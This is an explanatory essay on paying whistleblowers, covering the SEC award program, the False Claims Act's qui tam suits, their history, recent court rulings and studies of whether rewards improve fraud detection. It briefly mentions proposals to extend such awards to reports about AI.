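# Paying whistleblowers: the SEC award program, the False Claims Act and proposals for AI

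## How paying for inside information is meant to work

A whistleblower award is money that a government pays to a person whose information leads to a penalty, usually a percentage of what the government collects. Congress passed the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the federal government, during the Civil War, but most of the growth in awards is recent. Congress raised the awards under the False Claims Act in 1986 and those for reporting tax evasion to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2006. In 2010 it ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, to pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati 2017) describes the tax and securities laws as a shift from public investigators to paid informants. In 2012 the IRS paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, who had revealed how the Swiss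 bank UBS encouraged Americans to evade tax. Some researchers and legislators now want similar awards for people who report the smuggling of AI chips, dangerous AI development or breaches of an AI treaty.

### Who knows, and why they keep quiet

Regulators see little from outside a company. Earlier research cited in *Noise Reduction* (Casey and Niblett, 2014) found that the SEC detected only 7 percent of alleged major corporate scandals between 1996 and 2004. People close to a violation nearly always know about it. An insider (an employee, contractor or supplier who learns of a violation through their work) may already have the document that an investigator would spend months looking for. Givati (2016) adds in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* that investigators use up resources, whereas an award only moves money from one party to another.

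*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases collected from the professional body's members. Tips exposed 43 percent of the cases, compared with 15 percent for internal audit, and employees sent 55 percent of the tips. But these were frauds against employers, such as fake invoices, so employees who reported them were helping their employer. The figures don't measure how often employees report wrongdoing by the employer itself.

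Whistleblowers often suffer serious harm for reporting. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, meaning dismissal, harassment or other punishment for reporting. The ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent, and at least four people received death threats. Between 40 and 83 percent worried that nobody would act on their reports. The lists contain only people who spoke up, succeeded and became well known, so the sample excludes anyone who stayed silent because of these risks.

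Whistleblowers can also struggle to find another job, a problem legal scholars often raise. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (2024) models employers who avoid applicants they think likely to report them. Direct evidence of this practice is scarce, since managers have every reason to hide it. Whistleblowers have lawyers to pay as well. Some risk prosecution because, as Depoorter and De Mot point out in *Whistle Blowing* (2004), the best witnesses to a fraud often took part in it. Casey and Niblett describe a case in China, where the football association promised amnesty and anonymity to referees who admitted fixing matches. The referee Gong Jianping came forward, and the association had him arrested. He received a ten-year sentence and died eighteen months later.

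Lawmakers mostly tried protecting whistleblowers before they tried paying them. By the early 1990s three-quarters of US states had whistleblower laws, which typically let a punished employee sue for reinstatement and lost pay. Callahan and Dworkin (1992), in *Do Good and Get Rich*, conclude that these laws had failed to increase reporting. Some of their evidence is thin, such as a study of three states that found only three appellate cases in four years, because it counted lawsuits rather than reports. A more relevant survey of several thousand federal employees found only a slight increase in whistleblowing after a protective law passed. This is unsurprising, because an employee who wins such a suit ends up, after a good deal of trouble, roughly where she started, whereas an award can leave her better off.

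### The insider's choice

Suppose the insider treats reporting as a bet. She reports if

(p × s × F) + m > c

where p is the chance that her report leads to a penalty and an award, s is the award's share of the penalty, and F is the penalty that the government actually collects. The term m is her moral motive, the value in dollars that she puts on doing the right thing, and c is everything that reporting costs her. Casey and Niblett use the same condition without a separate term for m.

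If a tip has a 10 percent chance of leading to a $20 million penalty and the whistleblower's share is 20 percent, the expected award is 0.1 × 0.2 × $20 million, or $400,000. An insider who expects to lose $250,000 in pay and legal fees should report even if she cares only about the money. One who expects to lose $1 million will stay quiet unless doing the right thing is worth at least $600,000 to her.

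Because the terms are multiplied, halving the chance of success lowers the expected award as much as halving the penalty. A 10 percent chance is not especially pessimistic. The agency has to take up the tip, prove the violation, collect the money and agree that the tip helped. If each step has a 60 percent chance, p is about 13 percent.

The formula probably makes reporting look more attractive than it feels to the whistleblower. An expected award of $400,000 is a one-in-ten chance of $4 million and otherwise nothing, while the costs tend to come early whether or not an award is paid. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that people who dislike risk may withhold strong evidence for this reason.

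As for m, Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87 percent of their cases and a financial one in only 27 percent. But only four of the 30 people used a procedure that could have paid them, so the second figure is weak evidence that money hardly matters. Money might also weaken the moral motive, but experiments on this conflict.

### What the firm has to fear

Awards are meant to detect violations that have happened and to deter new ones by making firms afraid of being found out. Deterrence depends on how likely it is that at least one insider will report. If n people know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability q, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 50 people, it is about 39 percent when q is 1 percent and about 78 percent when q is 3 percent. An award that raises q from 1 to 3 percent can therefore double the firm's risk of exposure, even though about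 97 percent of insiders would still stay silent.

Whether this deters the firm depends on how often reports lead to penalties. In Casey and Niblett's example, a dishonest contractor gains $6 million from fraud and pays $20 million if caught, so fraud pays unless the chance of a penalty exceeds 30 percent. Randomly auditing 50 of 1,000 contracts gives a chance of 5 percent. Even the lower figure of 39 percent would be enough if every report led to a penalty. But suppose only one report in ten does, as in the insider's bet above, and that each report succeeds or fails separately. Then even with 50 people each having a 3 percent chance of reporting, the chance of a penalty is only about 14 percent, and fraud still pays. To deter the contractor, the agency would have to act on far more tips, or the penalty would have to rise to about $43 million.

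The arithmetic also assumes that the 50 people decide independently, but they may well not, because they share an employer, a set of loyalties and perhaps the memory of how the last person who complained was treated. An employer that screens out likely informants when hiring also lowers everyone's probability of reporting. Suppose that in nine firms out of ten nobody would ever report, and that in the tenth each insider would do so with probability 10 percent. The average is still 1 percent per person, but the chance that somebody reports at a firm picked at random is about 10 percent rather than 39 percent. A firm can also reduce the chance of a report by letting fewer people know. If only five insiders know and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent.

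Paying only the first informant can speed up reporting, because an employee who suspects that a colleague is about to report has reason to hurry. If she has no rival, she may have reason to wait, since a fraud that runs longer may yield a larger recovery and so a larger award. Depoorter and De Mot argue that competition among informants only partly prevents this delay, because stigma and poor job prospects still discourage people from reporting.

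### Two ways to pay

A government can let informants sue on its behalf. In these qui tam suits, a private person, called the relator, takes the violator to court and receives a share of the recovery. The False Claims Act is the leading example of a law that allows them. The Justice Department may take over the suit, which lawyers call intervention. If it declines, the relator can carry on alone, so officials can't end the case just by ignoring it.

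Or the government can set up an agency award program, as the SEC has. The insider sends in a tip, and the agency alone decides whether to act and what to pay. This is much cheaper for her because she has no lawsuit to finance, and she can also stay anonymous. But if the agency isn't interested, she can't pursue the case herself. Years before the SEC had its present program, Harry Markopolos, an outsider, spent nine years sending it warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment business. He showed that there were not enough options in the world for the strategy Madoff claimed to be running. The SEC failed to follow up the warnings properly, and the business turned out to be a Ponzi scheme.

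### How large an award

A larger award brings in more reports, including bad ones. Casey and Niblett show this with an example in which the penalty is $20 million and reporting costs the insider $250,000. An insider with solid proof is sure to win an award, while one with a rumor has a 10 percent chance. If insiders weigh only the money, the one with proof reports once the award exceeds 1.25 percent of the penalty, and the one with a rumor once it exceeds 12.5 percent. At 10 percent, the agency hears only from people with proof. At 25 percent, the expected award for reporting a rumor is $500,000, so people with rumors report too.

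Now suppose that 100 sound tips and 400 empty ones reach an agency that can't tell them apart and can afford 50 investigations. On average it catches ten of the 100 fraudulent firms. Each firm then faces an expected penalty of $2 million, well short of the $6 million it gains. (Casey and Niblett put the expected penalty at $4 million, because they use the share of investigations that succeed instead of the share of fraudulent firms caught. Fraud pays either way.)

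This is why they favor qui tam suits, where the expense of going to court falls hardest on people with weak cases. The argument holds only if the agency can't sort tips cheaply and insiders know how good their evidence is. Where those conditions don't hold, qui tam suits lose much of their advantage. A court case may also deter an insider who has excellent proof but no savings.

In Givati's 2016 model, an employer may break the law and an employee may report it. The best award for society at first rises with the harm the employee would suffer for reporting, because it takes a larger award to deter the employer. Once the harm to informants outweighs the benefit of enforcing the law, society does better to pay nothing and tolerate the violation. That threshold is presumably higher for more harmful violations.

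False reports produce the same pattern. If a false report can get an honest firm penalized, the firm gains less by obeying the law, so the award must rise to make breaking it even riskier. Once false reports succeed often enough, the necessary award would attract too many of them, and the best award is again zero.

Givati's 2017 article describes some odd consequences of this model. Minor violations may call for larger awards than serious ones, because their penalties are often lower and a low penalty deters only if detection is likely. A young employee at a start-up may need a bigger award than a car worker about to retire, who has less of a career to lose. Givati found that the SEC and IRS rules for setting awards include none of the model's main factors.

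Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, observe that false reports have not been a major problem for several US programs. Where retaliation is severe, they recommend larger awards together with tougher punishment for lying, and they think awards are unworkable where courts make too many mistakes. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters little as long as few succeed. That seems right for honest firms, but agency staff still have to read the false tips.

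Informants also have motives other than money. *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) leaves out awards altogether and models employees who report to clear their conscience, to improve social welfare or to impose costs on the employer. The best policy depends on which motive applies, and generally involves neither maximum penalties nor routine pursuit of every complaint, even when pursuit costs nothing. One possible reason motive matters is that a ruinous penalty would encourage a spiteful employee to report even a trivial breach, but might keep a public-spirited one quiet about a serious breach.

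Motive may also affect the quality of tips. Casey and Niblett suggest that people who report out of moral outrage could have better information than people who report for money, while people who want revenge may not have good information. But the same person can have several motives. Of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, at least a third bore a grudge and nearly all had a moral motive. Unpaid tips can also be poor. Casey and Niblett cite Australia's benefits agency, which received about 2,115 anonymous calls a week about welfare cheats and paid for none of them. In 2010 the calls led to more than 43,000 reviews. Fewer than one in five reviews reduced anybody's payments, saving a little over $2.3 million in total, or about $290 for each reduction.

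### Four questions for any scheme

Schemes that look similar can give an insider very different chances of being paid. Four questions reveal most of the differences.

1. Which breach does the scheme pay for? Engstrom (2014), in *Whither Whistleblowing?*, argues that the choice between designs turns on how direct the harm is and how clear the law is. An insider can recognize a false invoice. She will find it much harder to estimate her chance of success if the rule is vague.

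2. Where does the money come from? A percentage of the penalty is worth nothing if the violator goes to prison without paying a fine, or has no assets within the government's reach.

3. Who decides? A court, an agency or some other body may control whether the case goes ahead and how much the informant receives. It matters a great deal whether she can continue when officials lose interest.

4. What does the informant risk? For one person the answer is an awkward year and a new job. For another it is a career, a prison term or physical danger, and a share that easily persuades the one may be far too small for the other.

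## The False Claims Act: private suits on the government's behalf

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, when contractors were selling shoddy supplies to the Union army, but private suits for a share of the fine, known as qui tam suits, are much older. The earliest example in the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) dates from 695, when King Wihtred of Kent promised half the fine to anyone who informed on a freeman for working on the Sabbath. By the sixteenth century such laws were common in England, and informers often abused them. Some used forgotten statutes to pursue grudges, and others threatened to sue unless they were paid. Crowds in London began beating up informers, and in 1566 Elizabeth I issued a proclamation to protect them. Despite these abuses, the American colonies and the first Congresses also passed qui tam laws.

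The 1863 act gave a successful relator half the recovery. It also allowed suits over frauds that the government had already found, and by the early 1940s some relators were copying criminal indictments into civil complaints. Attorney General Francis Biddle likened them to parasites. In 1943 Congress barred suits based on information the government already had. It also cut the relator's share to at most 10 percent when the government took over the case and 25 percent when it didn't. This ended the copying, but an insider who had told an official about a fraud could now lose the right to sue over it because the government already knew.

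Senator Charles Grassley, who led the 1986 reform, told the Senate that the Justice Department's own economic crime council had called enforcement against defense procurement fraud inadequate. Congress raised the relator's share, increased damages from double to triple and gave relators a remedy for retaliation. It also replaced the 1943 bar with a narrower one, aimed at suits based on information that was already public. Relators filed 31 suits in fiscal year 1987 and 548 ten years later.

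### What a violator owes

Under the U.S. Code (2020), a person breaks the law by knowingly claiming federal money on false grounds, using a false record to support such a claim, or evading a payment owed to the government, such as a customs duty. The act doesn't cover tax fraud. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. She only has to show that the violation more likely than not took place, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

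The violator owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The statute sets that penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, a range that rises with inflation. A court can reduce the damages to double the loss if the violator reports itself within 30 days of learning the facts, cooperates fully and doesn't yet know of an investigation.

When a fraud consists of many small bills, the penalties can be much larger than the damages. Jessica Penelow and Christine Brancaccio accused the drug company Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, of marketing two HIV drugs for unapproved uses and thereby causing false claims to government health programs. They won at trial, and the judgment came to about $1.6 billion, which Drew, Herbert and colleagues break down into $360 million in triple damages and more than $1.2 billion in penalties. The government's loss was therefore about $120 million,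 and Janssen owes more than 13 times that unless it wins its appeal.

### From filing to payment

Suppose an employee of a defense contractor knows that her employer has overcharged the government by $4 million. She hires a lawyer and files a complaint in the name of the United States. The U.S. Code requires her to file it under seal, which keeps it from the public and from the company. She must also give the Justice Department a copy and substantially all the important evidence she has.

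The department then investigates without officially telling the employer about the suit. It has 60 days, but judges can grant extensions for good cause, and investigations often take years.

Next the department decides whether to intervene. If it does, its lawyers run the case. The relator remains a party, but the judge can limit how many witnesses she calls, and the department can settle over her objection if the judge finds the terms fair. If the department declines, she can run the case herself. The department can still ask for copies of the filings and can join later if it has good cause. Once the judge lifts the seal, the employer receives the complaint and the relator's name normally becomes public, so she loses the anonymity that an SEC informant can keep.

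If the case succeeds, the contractor owes triple damages, or $12 million on the $4 million loss. If the government intervenes, the relator receives 15 to 25 percent, or $1.8 million to $3.0 million, depending on how much she contributed. If it does not, she receives 25 to 30 percent, or $3.0 million to $3.6 million. Either way, the government keeps at least $8.4 million if the contractor pays in full, more than twice what it lost. These sums exclude penalties, but a settlement usually brings in less than triple damages. If the government intervenes and the contractor settles for $8 million, the relator receives $1.2 million to $2.0 million.

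A winning relator recovers her reasonable legal fees and expenses from the defendant, on top of her share. If she loses, the government doesn't cover her costs. If she ran the case without the government, the judge can also make her pay the defendant's legal fees on finding that her claim was clearly frivolous or brought mainly to harass. Many lawyers take these cases for a share of the award, which helps a relator who has no savings, but she first has to persuade a lawyer that the case is worth years of unpaid work.

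The act has a separate remedy for retaliation. An employee, contractor or agent who suffers it can sue within three years for her old job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other harm. She doesn't need to win the fraud case to do so.

### Who can't sue, and who gets less

Under the first-to-file rule, once a relator has sued, only the government can bring a related suit based on the same facts while the first is pending. The seal adds to the pressure to report first, because an employee can't tell whether a colleague has already filed.

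The court must dismiss a relator's suit if substantially the same allegations have already come out in the news media, in a federal report or investigation, or in a federal hearing to which the government is a party, unless the government opposes dismissal or the relator is an "original source". A relator is an original source if she gave the government her information before it became public, or if she has independent knowledge that materially adds to the public account and gave it to the government before suing.

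Until 2010 the bar was stricter, because relators needed "direct and independent" knowledge and the government could not prevent a dismissal by objecting. The current version leaves more room for people who aren't insiders, such as an analyst who spots a suspicious pattern in billing data. But even an original source may get at most 10 percent if the case rests mainly on public disclosures.

Insiders who took part in the fraud can also sue. But if the relator planned and initiated the fraud, the court can reduce her share as far as it thinks appropriate. Any relator convicted of a crime for her part in the fraud gets nothing. A junior accountant who entered false figures on a manager's orders would probably keep her full share unless she was convicted.

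### When the government wants the case to end

The Justice Department can ask the court to dismiss a qui tam suit. The relator is entitled to notice and a hearing, but the court can dismiss the suit over her objection. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government can seek dismissal even after it has declined to take over a case, so long as it intervenes first.

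In September 2020 Ventavia, a company running three of the sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Brook Jackson as a regional director. Within about two weeks she had repeatedly warned her supervisors about breaches of the trial rules and had contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the FDA. In January 2021 she filed a sealed suit against Ventavia, Pfizer and another contractor. She later argued that the government would not have authorized or bought the vaccine if it had known about problems with the data.

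The Justice Department declined to intervene, so Jackson continued the suit alone. The department then filed a statement supporting the defendants' request to dismiss the case. The judge dismissed her first complaint but let her file another with a new theory of the fraud. The government then moved to intervene and end the suit, arguing that her claims had no merit and conflicted with public health policy, and that the case would burden the FDA and other agencies with demands for documents. Judge Don Willett and two colleagues on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* and also rejected her retaliation claim.

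The government's reasons went beyond the merits of Jackson's allegations. It was the alleged victim of the fraud, and it stood by the vaccine it had bought. An insider whose report embarrasses the agency that paid may find that the agency would rather not hear it. Her right to sue without the government protects her if officials ignore her report, but much less if they oppose her suit.

### Recoveries since 1986

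The table gives the main figures from the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*, which run to the end of September 2025. "Joined" includes cases that the government pursued another way, such as through an administrative proceeding.

| | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 1987–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New qui tam suits | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| New matters without a relator | 401 | 7,573 |
| All settlements and judgments | $6.89 billion | $85.65 billion |
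| Qui tam suits the government joined | $3.05 billion | $53.11 billion |
| Qui tam suits the government declined | $2.29 billion | $7.86 billion |
| Relators' awards, joined suits | $286 million | $8.60 billion |
| Relators' awards, declined suits | $44 million | $1.37 billion |

Relators now start most of the cases. Their suits produced 78 percent of the money recovered in 2025 and 71 percent of the money recovered since 1986, though the government might have found some of the frauds without them.

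Relators filed an average of about 665 suits a year from 2010 to 2023, then 980 in 2024 and 1,297 in 2025. Most of the recent growth has been outside the act's traditional areas. Suits that didn't mainly concern the health department or the Defense Department rose from 324 in 2023 to 798 in 2025. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* lists tariff evasion, cybersecurity failures by contractors and pandemic relief fraud among its priorities, but doesn't say how many suits relators filed in each. Health care cases still bring in most of the money, more than $5.7 billion in 2025.

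The record total for 2025 includes money that nobody has collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that some of the large judgments are on appeal, including the one against Janssen. The government declined to join that case, which accounts for about 70 percent of the year's recoveries from declined suits. The other declined suits account for about $650 million.

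This also explains why relators appear to have done so badly. Their awards fell by 31 percent in the record year, to $330 million. That was about 6 percent of qui tam recoveries, though the legal minimum is normally 15 percent. The department counts a judgment as a recovery when a court enters it, but calculates awards on the money it collects. If the Janssen judgment stands in full, the two relators will be due at least $410 million between them, more than all relators received in 2025.

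Leaving out 2025 gives a better idea of the usual shares. From 1987 to 2024, relators received about 17 percent of recoveries in suits the government joined and 24 percent in suits it declined to join. Both are near the bottom of the legal ranges. The true rates are somewhat higher, because a relator gets a share of only the part of a settlement that her own claims produced.

Whether the government joins a suit matters far more to an insider than the difference between a 17 and a 24 percent share. Joined suits account for 87 percent of all the money that relators' cases have brought in. Declined suits accounted for even less until recently, as fiscal years 2022 and 2025 together produced 44 percent of everything they have recovered. The government presumably picks the strongest cases, and its investigators and reputation probably also make those cases stronger. The totals don't show how much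 each effect contributes, but they suggest that when the government declines, a relator should expect her chances to fall by much more than her share rises.

Dividing all the awards by all the suits gives about $546,000 for each suit filed. This average is a poor guide to what a typical relator can expect. A few very large cases raise it, and many relators get nothing. Some suits have several relators, who split the award, and the lawyers take a share. But many of the 2,277 suits filed in 2024 and 2025 have not yet produced a result, which lowers the average.

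### Whether private suits are constitutional

A relator sues in the name of the United States, although no official chose her for the job and the President can't fire her. Critics think this violates three clauses of Article II of the Constitution: the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the President; the Take Care Clause, which makes the President responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed; and the Appointments Clause, which governs how officers of the United States get their posts.

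Courts had rejected constitutional challenges to qui tam suits for decades when Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his *Polansky* dissent that there were "substantial arguments" against the suits. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Supreme Court should consider the question in an appropriate case, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Defendants have since pressed these arguments in other cases.

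One of them was the employer of Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had sued in 2019. She alleged that it and related companies gave Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, false diagnosis codes to collect higher payments. The government declined to take over the case. On September 30, 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle of the federal district court in Tampa dismissed it. She was the first judge to dismiss a suit under the act on the ground that its qui tam provisions were unconstitutional. Mizelle reasoned that relators exercise core executive power without answering to the President, and that Zafirov was therefore an officer of the United States who had not been properly appointed.

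Zafirov appealed, and so did the Justice Department, which has gone on defending qui tam suits under President Trump. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, unanimously vacated the ruling. An officer has to hold a continuing position and to exercise significant authority. The court found that relators fail the first test, so it never reached the second. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) sets out the four considerations behind this:

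- A relator's role is temporary, because it covers only the case she has brought.
- A case may last for years, but her duties never extend beyond it.
- She has no salary and gets at most a single payment, which depends on winning.
- The role is personal to her, since a second relator can't displace her and take over the case.

The awkward precedent was *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Supreme Court treated an independent counsel as an officer even though the job was temporary and limited to a single investigation. The Eleventh Circuit replied that a successor could take over an independent counsel's investigation, and that the counsel was paid from a permanent public fund. Neither is true of a relator. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't address the critics' main objection, which seems to be to what a private person can do in the government's name, even briefly.

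That objection falls under the Vesting and Take Care Clauses, and the Eleventh Circuit sent the questions under both clauses back to the district court. The challengers' case is strongest when the government has declined to intervene, because the relator then makes the decisions and the final judgment can bind the United States. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, outside groups in the Janssen appeal also argue that Congress revived qui tam suits in 1986 because it did not trust the executive branch to enforce the law. If so, Congress was taking away a choice that belongs to the President. Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP* reports that the relators responded by citing an "unbroken 162-year history". Laws of this kind date back to the first Congresses, whose members included several people who wrote the Constitution.

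Defenders also point to the government's control over these suits. It can take over a suit, settle it or ask a court to dismiss it, and the Congressional Research Service found in 2013 that courts had generally considered this enough to satisfy the Take Care Clause. *Polansky* and the Jackson decision probably strengthen this argument, because the President retains some control if government lawyers can end a suit years after declining to take it over. But each extension of that control makes the relator more dependent on officials, and independence from them is the main advantage a qui tam suit gives an insider over a tip to an agency.

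The challengers object to private people conducting the government's lawsuits, not to the government paying for information, so even a complete victory would not affect agency award programs like the SEC's. Congress could also keep paying people who report fraud to the Justice Department, but those people would lose the right to pursue a case without the department.

Two other appeals courts may rule sooner than the court in Tampa. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, heard Janssen's appeal on March 18, 2026. Janssen's challenge relies on all three clauses. The Justice Department generally supports qui tam suits, but it told the court that the trial judge had made several errors and should reconsider the case. The court has since sent the parties to a mediator, so a settlement may leave the constitutional question undecided. In the Fifth Circuit, *United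 States ex rel. Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas* raises the same question. The full court upheld the law against an Article II challenge in 2001, but in 2025 Judges Stuart Kyle Duncan and James Ho each called for it to reconsider. The Jackson decision rested on the government's power to dismiss. The Sixth Circuit refused in January 2026 to take up an early appeal on the question, citing its 1994 precedent.

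No federal appeals court has yet struck down the provisions. Morgan Lewis expects the constitutional question to reach the Supreme Court soon, but Barnes & Thornburg considers review less likely now, because the appeals courts agree and part of Zafirov's case has gone back to the trial judge (*Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge*).

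## What the False Claims Act has done to the detection of fraud

Qui tam suits have brought in about $61 billion since 1986, but we can't tell from that total whether the False Claims Act has made fraud easier to detect, because nobody knows how much fraud stays hidden. Suppose the government catches 100 frauds one year and 150 the next. The chance of detection may have risen from 10 to 15 percent while companies committed 1,000 frauds in both years, or it may have stayed at 10 percent while the number of frauds rose from 1,000 to 1,500. Deterrence makes the count harder to interpret. If the chance of detection doubles from 10 to 20 percent and companies respond by committing 500 frauds instead of 1,000, the government still catches 100, so the count stays the same even though the law has halved fraud.

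Researchers can get around this problem in two main ways. They can look for places where the reward changed for reasons unrelated to the amount of fraud, and see whether reporting changed too. Or they can measure something that fraud affects whether or not anyone reports it, such as Medicare spending or the figures in company accounts. An influential study of who exposes corporate fraud does neither, but it is still the natural place to start.

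### Who exposes fraud at large companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, investigates who first brings fraud at large US companies to light. It is the source of the 7 percent figure for the SEC. The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004, since lawyers file such suits almost automatically when bad news sinks a company's share price. They kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for under $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles on each one to work out who had first brought it to light.

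The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees exposed 26, or 17 percent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, came next with 14.5 percent. Financial analysts exposed 14 percent, industry regulators and the news media 13 percent each, auditors 10.5 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The working paper version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), also puts employees first, at 19 percent, and gives 16 percent for industry regulators, 14 percent each for auditors and the media, and 6 percent for the SEC.

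The researchers credited only whoever exposed each fraud first. They attributed the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower. When an employee secretly tips off a journalist, the journalist gets the credit, so the 17 percent figure for employees may be too low.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" tests whether money matters by comparing health care with other industries. The government pays a large share of health care bills, so employees there can often bring a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care (about 7 of 17) and 14 percent elsewhere (about 19 of 135). With so few health care cases, two or three either way would change the result a good deal. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for two other explanations, that heavily regulated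 industries might attract more conscientious employees and that health care companies might have flatter hierarchies, in which more people can see what executives are doing.

But these are shares of detected frauds only. The employees' share would rise if rewards led health care workers to report frauds that would otherwise have stayed secret. It would also rise if employees just reported frauds that a regulator or journalist was about to expose, or if analysts were unusually bad at spotting fraud in hospitals. So the comparison is decent evidence that rewards affect who reports fraud, but much weaker evidence that they increase the number of frauds detected.

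The evidence that rewards don't encourage frivolous suits is weaker than it first appears. Dyck and colleagues drew that conclusion after finding a smaller proportion of frivolous suits in health care than in other industries. However, the suits they counted as frivolous were shareholder class actions that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Shareholders and their lawyers bring those suits, and they don't receive qui tam awards. If an employee filed a baseless qui tam complaint in the hope of an award, it would normally not appear in the figures.

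The same study has some evidence on protecting whistleblowers without paying them. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of public companies new protection against dismissal for reporting fraud. Employees' share of detected frauds then fell from 18 to 13 percent, and Dyck and colleagues concluded that the protection had not encouraged reporting. They may be right, but the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period. When one group exposes many more frauds, every other group's share falls, even if those groups report as often as before.

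### What happens when suits pay more

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied what happened when the expected award changed. They used a list of 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. The False Claims Act applies nationwide, but each federal appeals court interprets it for the trial courts in its own region, or circuit. The researchers picked out three rulings that made suits more lucrative in some circuits than in others:

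- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only if it had joined the suit. This gave relators more room to bargain. The researchers count the effect as ending in 2001, when the same court opened the way for judges to reduce triple damages as excessive.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
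- In 2007 a ruling in the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, let stand penalties far larger than the government's losses. The defendant was Amerigroup, a health insurer.

They then compared the change in the affected courts with the change in other courts over the same years. This removes the effects of nationwide trends and of lasting differences between courts. It also greatly reduces the problem of hidden fraud, because an increase in fraud could explain the results only if it happened to occur in the affected circuits, and not elsewhere, at about the time of the rulings.

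The affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. An average court received about three suits a year, so this is roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years. The Justice Department also spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits that it joined rose by 3.2 percent and the share that settled by 3 percent (apparently meaning percentage points). If money had mainly attracted people with nothing to report, the department would presumably have dropped more suits quickly, and fewer would have settled.

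Relators can sue wherever the company does business, so the researchers checked whether suits had moved to the friendlier courts. They found no drop in suits elsewhere. They also looked at cases the department had started without a relator, to see whether it had become more aggressive in the affected circuits. The rulings had a significantly smaller effect on those cases.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling gave the department a new reason to join suits, because otherwise a relator and a company could make a deal at the government's expense. A rise in joined suits may therefore reflect officials protecting the government's interests more than relators bringing better evidence, and joined suits are more likely to settle. The paper attributes the third ruling to an appeals court but cites an opinion by a trial court in northern Illinois, whose rulings other courts did not have to follow. About 2,500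 other suits from the period were still sealed, and nobody knows how they would change the results. Still, the study is better evidence on the effect of rewards than a comparison between industries, and it points to a modest increase in suits with no loss of quality.

Critics of awards also worry that employees will go straight to the government and give employers no chance to fix problems. Dey and colleagues found that the share of employees' suits that began with an internal complaint had not fallen. Suits that skipped this step were, if anything, more likely to settle, at about 30 percent compared with 25 percent. But the researchers could study only complaints that ended in court, so they couldn't tell how long employees had waited for an answer before suing or how many problems companies had fixed without a suit.

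Interviews with relators help explain why awards and internal complaints can coexist. For a 2010 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim and two colleagues interviewed people who had sued drug companies. According to Dey and colleagues, the interviews showed that nearly all the insiders had first complained to a superior or through an internal procedure. Only a few had intended to sue, and the company's response led the others to do so. These are the relators' own accounts, and someone who wanted the money from the start has reasons not to admit it. But even an employee who first complained with no thought of an award has to decide, once her boss has ignored her, whether suing is worth several years in court. A larger award can affect that decision.

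Many relators in the drug industry had been close to the misconduct. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* covers 41 complaints that accused manufacturers of promoting drugs for unapproved uses. The 55 relators behind them were 39 sales representatives, 11 sales or accounting managers, and five doctors with no ties to the company. A sales representative knows what the company told her to say to doctors, and she may have said it and be worried about the consequences. Dyck and colleagues found that the wish to avoid legal liability seemed relevant in 35 percent of the cases where they knew the employee's name, slightly more than the 29 percent in which an employee had filed a qui tam suit.

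### What relators gain and lose

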